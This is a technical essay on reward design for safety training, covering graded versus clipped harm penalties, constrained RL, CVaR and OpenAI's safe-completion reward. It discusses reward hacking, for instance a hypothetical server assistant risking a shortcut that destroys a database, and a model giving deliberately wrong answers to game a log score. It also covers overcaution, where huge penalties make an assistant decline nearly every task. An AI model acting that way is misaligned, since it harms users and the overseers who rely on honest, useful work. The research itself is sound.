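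Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Crash Course*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained a 16-kilogram walking robot at Disney Research to fall softly into a chosen pose. To calculate the penalty, they multiplied the contact force on each part by a sensitivity weight and squared the result. One policy gave all parts a weight of 1. Another gave the battery pack a weight of 5, so the same force on it produced a penalty 25 times as large.

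The heavier weight reduced the typical force on the battery from 36 newtons to zero. The 95th percentile, which only the worst 5% of falls exceed, matters more for severity, and it dropped from 3322 to 811 newtons. In exchange, the robot matched its target pose less closely, with the average joint error rising from 0.32 to 0.42 radians. Only the reward changed, and the worst outcomes became much milder. However, both penalties were graded, so the experiment shows the effect of a steeper penalty but doesn't test whether grading itself helps.

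Strauch and colleagues also capped forces at 10,000 newtons during training, because the physics simulator sometimes produces absurdly large values. The cap probably hid few differences in severity, since it is three times the 95th percentile of the less careful policy's battery impacts.

A third project shows that rewarding a technique instead of penalizing damage can teach a robot to fall in a harmful way. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) first tried rewarding their robot for bracing with its arms. It pushed against the ground with straight arms, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. With penalties on contact forces and overloaded joints, it learned to bend its arms into a triangle that spreads the impact. The comparison was again with controllers not trained to fall.

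### Safe completions at OpenAI

The largest experiment on language models comes from OpenAI. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a change in safety training that the company introduced with GPT-5. Its earlier models, including the reasoning model o3, learned to judge from the user's request whether to help fully or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 fully answered a request for the electrical details of a firework igniter when it was phrased in neutral engineering language, but refused a blunter version of the same request.

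Safe-completion training scores the answer instead of the decision to refuse. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores lie between 0 and 1. Safety is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the content policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation. Values in between are for borderline violations of low severity. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives.

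The scores below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full help with a harmless request | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Detailed help that slightly oversteps the policy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear instructions for shoplifting | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear instructions for a weapon | 1 | 0 | 0 |

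OpenAI's public summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, describes the penalties as stronger for more severe violations. The reward does distinguish borderline violations from definite ones, but every definite violation scores 0, however severe, and so does a safe but completely unhelpful answer.

Because the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, training can favor a mild violation if it makes the answer helpful enough. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.8 and a safety score of 0.5 earns 0.4, the same as a completely safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.4.

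The break-even risk is also high. Suppose a full answer earns 1 if the grader judges it acceptable and 0 if the grader judges it a definite violation, while the safe answer earns 0.6. The full answer scores higher on average whenever the chance of a definite violation is below 40%, and this threshold is the same for the shoplifting instructions and the weapon.

### The matched pair of models

Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. One received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

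The test used about 9000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, two-thirds of them about illegal activity, and each model answered every prompt four times. A grading model labelled each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use (where the answer could serve either purpose). In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts.

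A model rated the harm in each answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. This grader did not see OpenAI's content policy. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers had smaller shares of moderate and high harm than the refusal-trained model's. On malicious prompts, the clearest change was a drop in high-harm answers. On benign and dual-use prompts, most of the shift was from moderate harm to low or negligible.

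The paper gives the most detail for biology, where a precise answer could help someone build a weapon. On 620 biology prompts, 3.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were high harm and 11.0% were moderate harm. Together, moderate and high harm made up 14.7% of its unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the matched pair, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were again milder.

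Shares like these can mislead because they leave out the safe answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which ten are unsafe and four of those are severe, so the severe share is 40%. If training adds ten mild violations and changes nothing else, the share drops to 20%, even though the model gives just as many severe answers as before and breaks the rules more often. This worry is plausible because the matched safe-completion model did slightly worse than its partner on malicious requests about illegal activity.

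Yuan and colleagues also plotted severity as a share of all answers, and the more severe categories still shrank. For the biology prompts, the percentages understate the difference between GPT-5 Thinking and o3, because GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe answers overall.

### What the human reviewers found

Automatic graders could miss the same problems as the models they grade, so OpenAI also recruited human reviewers. Three to five of them compared each pair of answers to 2000 prompts about illegal activity, without knowing which model wrote which answer or seeing the content policy. They rated each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and the researchers counted 2 or 3 as safe.

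| Measure | Refusal-trained, matched pair | Safe-completion, matched pair | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Average safety rating | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The share of answers rated 0, the worst rating, fell by 33% in the matched pair and by 50% between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The share of unsafe answers, those rated 0 or 1, fell by less, from 13% to 10% in the matched pair (about a quarter) and from 15% to 10% between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (a third). Rounding errors are too small to explain these differences.

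This is good evidence that the failures became milder, and it doesn't depend on OpenAI's policy or graders. But the reviewers' lowest rating, 0, covers everything from a moderately harmful answer to a catastrophic one, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the worst answers became rarer.

### What else changed between the models

The matched pair shows that safe-completion training as a whole made failures milder, but the graded reward was only one part of that training. Before reinforcement learning, the two models also learned from different example answers. The refusal-trained model could only comply or refuse, while the safe-completion model could also give general guidance and leave out the operational details. A model in the habit of leaving out those details will tend to commit milder violations when it misjudges a request, whatever reward comes afterwards.

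OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity as part of the new approach. The criterion changed from whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would make the harm materially easier to carry out, which is closer to a judgment of severity.

The helpfulness score may matter as much as the grading. It rewards the model for offering a safe alternative, which is the remedy that Jarne Ornia and colleagues proposed for agents whose losses are capped. That incentive would still exist if the safety score were only 0 or 1.

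The scoring floor is another reason for doubt. If a moderately harmful violation and a highly harmful one both score 0, the reward can't have taught the model to prefer the first. It could have taught the model to stay near the borderline, which would also reduce high-harm answers. To isolate the effect of grading, OpenAI would have to train a third model with everything the same except that the safety score is rounded to 0 or 1, and Yuan and colleagues don't report one.

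The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is even weaker evidence about rewards, as the researchers acknowledge. The two models differ in architecture, training data and general ability. A more capable model may be better at recognizing which details are dangerous, so the drop from 42.7% to 14.7% shows improvement between two products but can't be attributed to rewards alone.

### Later studies of language models

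Outside researchers have since tested the behavior that safe-completion training aims for, though not the training itself. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same while the user's apparent intent changes from benign to ambiguous to malicious. They tested 20 models from several companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The results cast doubt on whether general guidance is a safe compromise. When models answered ambiguous requests at a high level, 58% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. High-level answers could still reveal weak points or useful strategies. When models instead turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, only 19% of the answers were unsafe. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score for help within safe limits. When it did give unsafe answers, it often failed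 to act on its own judgment of how to respond. Asked separately how it should respond to the same prompts, it usually chose a limited answer or a refusal.

The study can't confirm or refute OpenAI's finding about severity. Its grader rated harm from 0 to 3, but Uppaal and colleagues reduced the ratings to safe or unsafe before calculating their results. An unsafe high-level answer could well be less harmful than an unsafe direct one, but the results count both the same. The ratings for ambiguous prompts were also rough, differing from the human average by 0.78 points, compared with 0.56 for a single human rater.

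Other researchers have adopted graded safety rewards for small open models. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, wanted to make a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model safer with only 30 training prompts. For harmful requests, a judge gives the model's answer and its written reasoning a grade from 1 (no real help) to 5 (complete help), and the reward is

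0.75 × (5 − answer grade)/4 + 0.25 × (5 − reasoning grade)/4.

A refusal that follows fully harmful reasoning receives a reward of 0.75, and a fully harmful answer that follows harmless reasoning receives 0.25. The researchers chose this finer scale to strengthen the learning signal. Training reduced the share of unsafe responses, but the researchers did not compare this reward with a pass/fail version. They also measured only how often the model failed, not how severely.

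The grades also measure how complete the help was, not how much damage it could do. Complete instructions for a petty fraud and for a poison would both get a 5. If the reasoning was equally harmful, the reward is 0 in both cases, the same as for producing no answer.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) compares a two-valued safety reward with a finer one by using GRPO to train two chat models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The reward was either a 0-or-1 verdict or the judge's estimated probability that a response was safe. The paper recommends the probability for harmful prompts. But like the safety score of Jiang and colleagues, this probability hardly changes with severity once the judge is sure of a violation.

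The judge's mistakes can matter more than the choice between the two rewards. In a small audit of responses from late in training, human reviewers found ten harmful ones that the judge had confidently passed. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, scored the same responses and caught only one of the ten. Either reward would have given all ten full or nearly full marks for safety.

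## How can training keep severity in the signal?

If a judge misses the harm in an answer, no training algorithm can recover that information. When designers can measure severity, they have several ways to preserve the measurement until it reaches the policy. None of these methods repairs every kind of information loss, and some don't work if a floor has already clipped the rewards.

### Compressing large losses

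Clipping gives every loss beyond the floor the same value. A compressive transform shrinks large losses but keeps them in order. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, used a square root to train agents on Atari games:

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

The small last term keeps the function from becoming so flat that its inverse magnifies errors without limit. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used a logarithm in DreamerV3, an algorithm that learned more than 150 tasks with one group of settings:

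symlog(z) = sign(z) × ln(|z| + 1).

| Original loss | Square root alone | Square root plus 0.01z | Symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| −10 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| −100 | −9.0 | −10.0 | −4.6 |
| −1000 | −30.6 | −40.6 | −6.9 |
| −10,000 | −99.0 | −199.0 | −9.2 |

Both teams compressed the numbers that a network has to predict and left the reward unchanged. Compressing the reward itself would change which policy is best. Suppose the server's disk is full, and the assistant can either delete ten users' files (a certain −100) or run a command that has a 20% chance of destroying the database (−1000) and otherwise does no harm. The true averages are −100 and −200, so deleting the files is better. With symlog rewards, the averages are −4.6 and 0.2 × (−6.9) = −1.4, so the assistant runs the command. The plain square root also favors the command, with averages of −9.0 and −6.1.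 Both curves give the first hundred points of loss more weight than the next hundred, so a risk of a large loss can score better than a certain moderate loss.

The break-even formula shows how much risk this permits when the assistant can finish a task (+1), decline it (0) or destroy the database (−1000).

| Treatment of the reward | Highest acceptable risk of destroying the database |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
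| Square root | 1.3% |
| Symlog | 9% |
| Floor at −10 | 9% |
| Floor at −1 | 50% |

A symlog reward is therefore about as permissive here as a floor at −10. It still has an advantage over the floor, because an assistant that must delete either the file or the database will choose the file.

### Compressing only the predictions

Pohlen and colleagues used the transform in a version of DQN. The algorithm converts the network's prediction for the next situation back into points, adds the real reward, and compresses the total to get the new target. They proved that the best policy stays the same if the outcome of every action is certain, since an increasing function can't change how the actions rank.

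This guarantee fails when outcomes are random. A network trained on compressed targets learns the average of the compressed values, which differs from the compressed value of the true average. For the shortcut that destroys the database once in 100 tries, the average symlog value is 0.99 × 0.69 − 0.01 × 6.9 = 0.62. This converts back to +0.85 points, although the shortcut's true average is −9.01.

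Hafner and colleagues deal with this by having the critic predict the probability that the return falls near each of a series of fixed values. These values are spaced exponentially and reach almost half a billion in both directions. If they sit at whole-number steps on the symlog scale, the nearest ones to −1000 are −402 and −1096. The training target puts 14% of its weight on −402 and 86% on −1096, which averages to −1000. The algorithm's prediction is the average of the values on the original scale, weighted by their probabilities, so a well-trained critic gives the shortcut −9.01. The size of each update depends on the probabilities and not on the values, so a disaster causes no larger an update than an ordinary surprise. This removes the critic instability that made clipping attractive, while the critic's predictions still reflect the full loss.

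DreamerV3 also scales returns in a way that keeps the penalties for rare disasters large. It divides returns by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, smoothed over many batches, instead of by their standard deviation. In the earlier batch of 64 server tasks, those percentiles are −1 and +1, so the divisor is 2 and the destroyed database keeps an advantage of about −500, compared with −7.9 under ordinary normalization. That one outcome would dominate the update, and a cap on the gradient would then have to limit the update's size.

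Sullivan and colleagues got mixed results when they tested these methods in PPO. Symlog targets for the critic did the most to replace clipping on Atari, but they performed slightly worse than ordinary PPO on 35 control tasks whose rewards were already well scaled. The researchers judged the probability version harmful to PPO overall, perhaps because they had to choose one range of values for a whole set of tasks. Percentile scaling worked best alongside PPO's usual batch normalization, which brings back the limit of 7.9.

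However, a biased critic does less damage in PPO than in DQN. DQN picks actions by their predicted values, so it would choose the shortcut. PPO subtracts the prediction from the actual return, so if each task is a single action, a wrong prediction makes the updates noisier without changing their average. In longer tasks, the error can bias the updates through predictions of later rewards.

In *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, Dann and Thangarajah (2021) kept every training target small without compressing the reward. They split it into components worth 1, 2, 4, 8, … points, each filled to between −100% and 100%. A loss of 10 fills the first three components to −100% and the fourth to −37.5%, because 1 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 10. A loss of 1000 fills nine components to −100% and the tenth to about −96%. The network predicts each component separately, and the weighted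 sum of its predictions restores the full loss. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so randomness in the outcomes doesn't bias the result.

They tested the method on games in which rewards grow as the agent improves. One was a version of Pong that doubles the reward with every point the player scores. Agents trained with Pop-Art or the square-root method learned almost nothing in this game, while agents trained with the split reward made much more progress. On six ordinary Atari games, the split reward clearly beat both alternatives in three and lost to one of them in another. None of these games tests how the method handles rare disasters, where the weighted sum has a drawback. The tenth component is multiplied by 512, so a prediction error of 1% of that component shifts the total by about 5 points, more than the difference between finishing a task and failing harmlessly.

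All of these transforms replace clipping, so they avoid the damage it does to single samples, but they can't separate two outcomes that the reward function already scores the same.

### A separate cost for harm

In constrained reinforcement learning, designers measure harm with its own number, called the cost, and train the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit d. The usual method, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states compactly, maximizes

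reward − λ × (cost − d),

and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises; once the cost is below it, λ falls.

Suppose the assistant can finish a task by a slow, safe route, for a reward of 0.9, or try the shortcut. The shortcut succeeds 99% of the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise destroys the database, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 1000. Its average reward is 0.99 and its average cost is 10. Training favors the shortcut when λ, the weight on cost, is 0, but favors the safe route once λ passes 0.009, because 0.99 − 0.009 × 10 = 0.9. The designers have to decide how much harm they will tolerate, but not how many finished tasks a database is worth.

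The cost also needs to be graded by severity, because a cost of 0 or 1 has the same floor as a pass/fail reward. If the cost only counts violations, the shortcut's average cost is 0.01, and λ can still make up for that by rising to 9. But λ can't correct a comparison between two kinds of harm. In the earlier example, one route deletes a file 20% of the time and the other destroys the database 10% of the time. Their average violation counts are 0.2 and 0.1, so a limit of 0.15 permits only the route that destroys the database. If deleting a file costs 10 and destroying the database costs 1000, the averages are 2 and 100, and a limit of 5 permits only the route that deletes files.

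### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought constrained training to language models. Human workers at first labeled each answer safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness data trained a cost model with the loss

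−log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse × C_worse) − log σ(s_better × C_better),

where C is an answer's cost and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms place the border between safe and unsafe at a cost of zero. The first term also learns from pairs in which both answers are unsafe, so the cost can rank a bad answer against a worse one. As with other models trained on comparisons, the size of the gap between two costs doesn't measure how much more harm one answer does.

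The researchers trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, this way for three rounds, and human evaluators found it both more helpful and less harmful. They originally aimed to keep the cost of every possible answer at or below zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they constrained the average cost instead.

When a safety limit applies to the average cost, safe answers can offset a dangerous one. If 99 answers have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −1.48, which is within a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) distinguishes between meeting this average limit and making each answer safe. One way to prevent the offsetting is to replace every negative cost with zero before averaging. The average then becomes 0.5, which exceeds the limit. This also clips the signal,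 but only among harmless answers, where losing detail does little damage.

Later methods strengthen the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model probably meets its limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that limiting the average cost is often inadequate for rare, severe outcomes. It requires the new model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost. If one in 100 of the new model's answers has a cost of 50 and the reference model's answers never reach that cost, the new model fails, however safe its other answers are.

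This comparison works well with learned cost models because it depends only on the order of the costs. Doubling or squaring the cost of every severe answer doesn't change the result. The comparison would still fail if the cost had a ceiling, because all the severity levels above the ceiling would have the same cost.

Scoring harm separately preserves the information about severity that is lost when designers combine task success and harm into one bounded score. This requires a second set of labels and a second model, and later steps can still remove the information. When one answer in a group is harmful and the rest are otherwise equal, GRPO's normalization cancels both the size of the cost and λ. Normalizing the cost separately, as GDPO would, restores only the influence of λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids the training algorithm by applying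 the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes, leaving its parameters unchanged.

### Training on the worst outcomes

Ordinary training maximizes the average return, so many small successes can outweigh a rare disaster. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of only the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its use for language models, where training maximizes the average score of the worst fraction α of answers. A standard formula calculates it without sorting:

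CVaR = the largest value, over all thresholds t, of t − (average shortfall below t)/α.

For the shortcut with α = 5%, the best threshold is t = 1. One outcome in 100 falls short of it by 1001 points, so the average shortfall is 10.01 and the CVaR is 1 − 10.01/0.05 = −199.2. Dividing by α multiplies each shortfall by 20.

A floor removes everything that CVaR was meant to emphasize.

| Behavior | Worst 5%, true rewards | Worst 5%, floor at −1 |
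|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (destroys the database 1% of the time) | −199.2 | +0.6 |
| Deletes a file 20% of the time | −10 | −1 |
| Destroys the database 10% of the time | −1000 | −1 |
| Always fails harmlessly | −1 | −1 |

With true rewards, CVaR ranks harmless failure first and the likely database loss last. After clipping, the shortcut ranks first and the other three behaviors tie. The trainer therefore has to calculate CVaR from unclipped returns.

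CVaR helps when the reward records severity correctly but the designers want to give the worst cases more weight than an average would. It needs a lot of data, since at α = 5% only about three answers in a batch of 64 fall in the worst fraction. It can also make an assistant more cautious than the designers want. An assistant that maximizes CVaR would fail harmlessly every time rather than accept even a small chance of deleting a file.

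### How large a penalty has to be

Designers often guess how large a penalty should be. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derived a large enough size for environments in which the state and action fully determine the outcome. Once an agent reaches an unsafe state, they give it a reward of −C at every step from then on. Some states are not yet unsafe but make a violation inevitable, such as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. Thomas, Luo and Ma assume that the violation follows within H steps of reaching such a state.

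Let ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and let γ be the discount factor. An agent that takes an unsafe action can at best collect r_max for H steps before the penalty starts, for a return of

[r_max × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H]/(1 − γ).

An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the second number is larger, which requires

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

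For rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the penalty must exceed 2/0.904 − 1 = 1.21. If trouble can take up to 100 steps to arrive (H = 100), the penalty must exceed 4.46, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty.

A reward floor at −1 breaks this condition even in the first case. The unsafe action can then earn 9.6 points over its ten good steps and −1 at every later step, for a total return of −80.9. If the only safe course gives −1 at every step, its return is −100, so the agent chooses the violation. A floor can cause the same problem when the episode ends with a single penalty. That penalty must be about 121 to match a C of 1.21 at every step forever. A floor at −10 reduces it to 10, and the unsafe course can then return +0.5.

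The condition separates safe actions from unsafe ones but doesn't rank the unsafe ones by severity, since every violation gets the same penalty, C. That is enough if a safe action always exists. On the server with the full disk, deleting a file and destroying a database would still be penalized equally, so the designers would need a larger C for the database.

Chance makes the required penalty depend on how much safer one policy is than another. (The appendix of the 2022 paper sketches a condition for this case, but it divides an inequality by a number that its own definitions make negative, so the condition doesn't follow.) Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, include the difference explicitly. For undiscounted tasks that end in a safe goal or an unsafe state, they set the reward for the unsafe state below

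(R_min − R_max) × D/K,

where D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish, and K is the smallest difference between any two policies in the chance of ending safely. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, tasks take up to 100 steps and two policies differ in safety by one percentage point, the formula gives −2 × 100/0.01 = −20,000. A default clip at −10 would leave one two-thousandth of that.

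In practice nobody knows D and K for a complicated task, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty from the highest and lowest returns its critic has predicted so far. In a small grid world with lava, penalties that were too small led to more failures, and very large ones slowed learning.

### Disasters that training never samples

A penalty has no effect until the disaster occurs in training. If the assistant destroys a database once in 100,000 tasks and trains on 10,000, the chance that it never receives the penalty is about 90%. In that case, a penalty of −1,000,000 has no more effect than one of −1000.

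Agents can also forget the catastrophes they have learned to avoid. DQN trains on a store of recent experience, and *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) points out that a successful agent stops adding catastrophes to it. Once the old examples drop out, nothing prevents the policy from drifting back toward catastrophe. On simple tasks, ordinary DQN kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as it went on learning.

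Their remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to predict the chance that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the software copies the states that led up to it into a permanent danger store. The fear network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so catastrophes make up half of its lessons however rare they become. The agent's training target is then

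reward + best predicted future value − λ × F,

where F is the predicted chance of catastrophe and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The trauma memory that Chae and colleagues used for braking works on a similar principle, but intrinsic fear also penalizes the approach to a disaster.

Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, an accurate fear network lowers the average reward by at most λ × ε. With λ = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 per step. If the warning covers too few steps, F rises only when the catastrophe is already unavoidable, and the researchers found that fear then didn't seem to help. If it covers too many, ordinary states count as dangerous and ε grows.

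On the toy problems, agents with intrinsic fear learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. The researchers also tested it on Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. Scores improved in Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway, with the largest gain in Freeway. Agents also lost fewer lives in Asteroids.

Intrinsic fear compensates for the loss of rare samples, but its penalty saturates. F can't exceed 1, so the penalty can't exceed λ, and a file deletion predicted with certainty gets the same penalty as a database loss predicted with certainty. Designers could avoid this by training a separate fear network for each level of harm and giving each its own λ. Intrinsic fear also needs some examples of catastrophes to learn from.

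An agent can get examples of unsafe outcomes from a simulation. Thomas and colleagues trained an agent to learn a model of its environment and practice on simulated sequences of ten steps, which supplied 90% of the training samples. Engineers provided a test for unsafe states, so the agent could be penalized for a fall that happened only in the model. On four simulated robots, this matched or beat several safe-training methods without such a model, with a fraction of their violations. The approach depends on an accurate model, and a model is least reliable where the agent has little experience. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore raises the penalty for actions whose predicted results are uncertain.

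For the server assistant, designers could build a copy of the server on which the shortcut fails once in 10 tries instead of once in 100. A batch of ten tries would then contain a disaster 65% of the time instead of 10%. They should also divide the penalty by ten, so that the shortcut's average reward on the copy is 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, close to its real average of −9.01. Because the disasters are more frequent and less extreme, the critic can estimate that average more easily.

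### Why not make every penalty enormous?

Large penalties cause problems besides unstable training. With a penalty of 1,000,000 for destroying the database, an assistant that earns 1 for a finished task should decline whenever the risk is above one in a million. It can rarely be that sure, so it would decline nearly everything. In the robot experiments of Thomas and colleagues, raising C reduced violations substantially but made the reward grow more slowly.

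Errors in the severity labels also limit how large the penalty for a disaster can be. Suppose a grader mistakes one harmless success in 1000 for a destroyed database. With a penalty of 1000, a perfectly safe success earns 0.999 − 0.001 × 1000 = −0.001 on average, and the assistant does better by declining. With a penalty of 10, it earns 0.989. The penalty should therefore stay well below the reward for success divided by the rate of false alarms.

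Human labels are much noisier than that. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) first asked people to rate texts from 1 to 10. Two good raters often used the scale differently, and ratings drifted during training as people got used to the model's changing output. The researchers switched to asking which of four texts was best. Even then, two raters agreed only 38% of the time on which text was the most positive and 46% on which summary was best, where chance would give 25%. If people can't apply a ten-point scale consistently to short texts, labels that run from −1 to −1000 will need clear criteria, such as whether someone can restore the lost data.

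### When an unlimited penalty rewards wrong answers

Confidence training provides a mathematical argument for a bound. A pass/fail reward gives the same score to a confident error and a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a language model state its confidence q with each answer, and used the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. A wrong answer given with 60% confidence scores −0.36, and one given with 99% confidence scores −0.98.

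The logarithmic score is a common alternative. It subtracts −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a confident error has no limit. Like the Brier score, it makes honesty about confidence the best strategy. But the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. If it gives an answer that is right with probability p and states q = p, its average reward is

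- p − p(1 − p) = p² with the Brier score,
- p + p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p) with the logarithmic score.

The first always rises with p, so the model scores highest by giving its best answer. The second is −0.19 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0, so a model with an even chance of being right would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The same is true whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

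Let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for a right and a wrong answer at confidence p. Damani and colleagues proved that better answers always earn more only if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) never exceeds the reward for being correct. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite reward guarantees that better answers earn more. Raising the reward for a correct answer to 10 confines the problem to answers with less than about a 0.01% chance of being right.

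The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
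| Pass/fail plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The researchers used GRPO without dividing by the spread of each group's rewards, partly because that might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration. Later work such as *RL-ARC* (2026) still combines correctness with the Brier score.

This argument doesn't show that penalties for harm need a bound. The logarithmic score fails because the model can escape the penalty by being wrong on purpose. A model that destroys a database can't escape in that way if the penalty applies however the destruction happens. An assistant can, however, avoid a huge penalty by declining every task, which is a similar problem. Like the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, the Brier score doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

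### What a reversed sign can pursue

If a reward records severity in full, a bug that reverses its sign can train the model to produce the worst outcome. Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue stories in a positive tone when a change to their code introduced this bug. Reversing the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. The researchers had instructed raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

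In the server example, reversing the sign would turn the rewards +1, −1, −10 and −1000 into −1, +1, +10 and +1000. The assistant would then look for databases to destroy, since even a 1% chance of success would be worth about 10 points. If rewards were floored at −1 before the reversal, all three failures would earn +1. The assistant would still try to fail, but it would earn no more for destroying a database than for making a harmless error, and the easiest failure is usually harmless.

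The floor limits this damage by discarding information that a correct run needs. Ziegler and colleagues proposed a remedy that keeps that information, modeled on the cord that lets any worker at a Toyota factory stop the production line. With such a mechanism, any rater who saw the model's output turn bad could have halted training.
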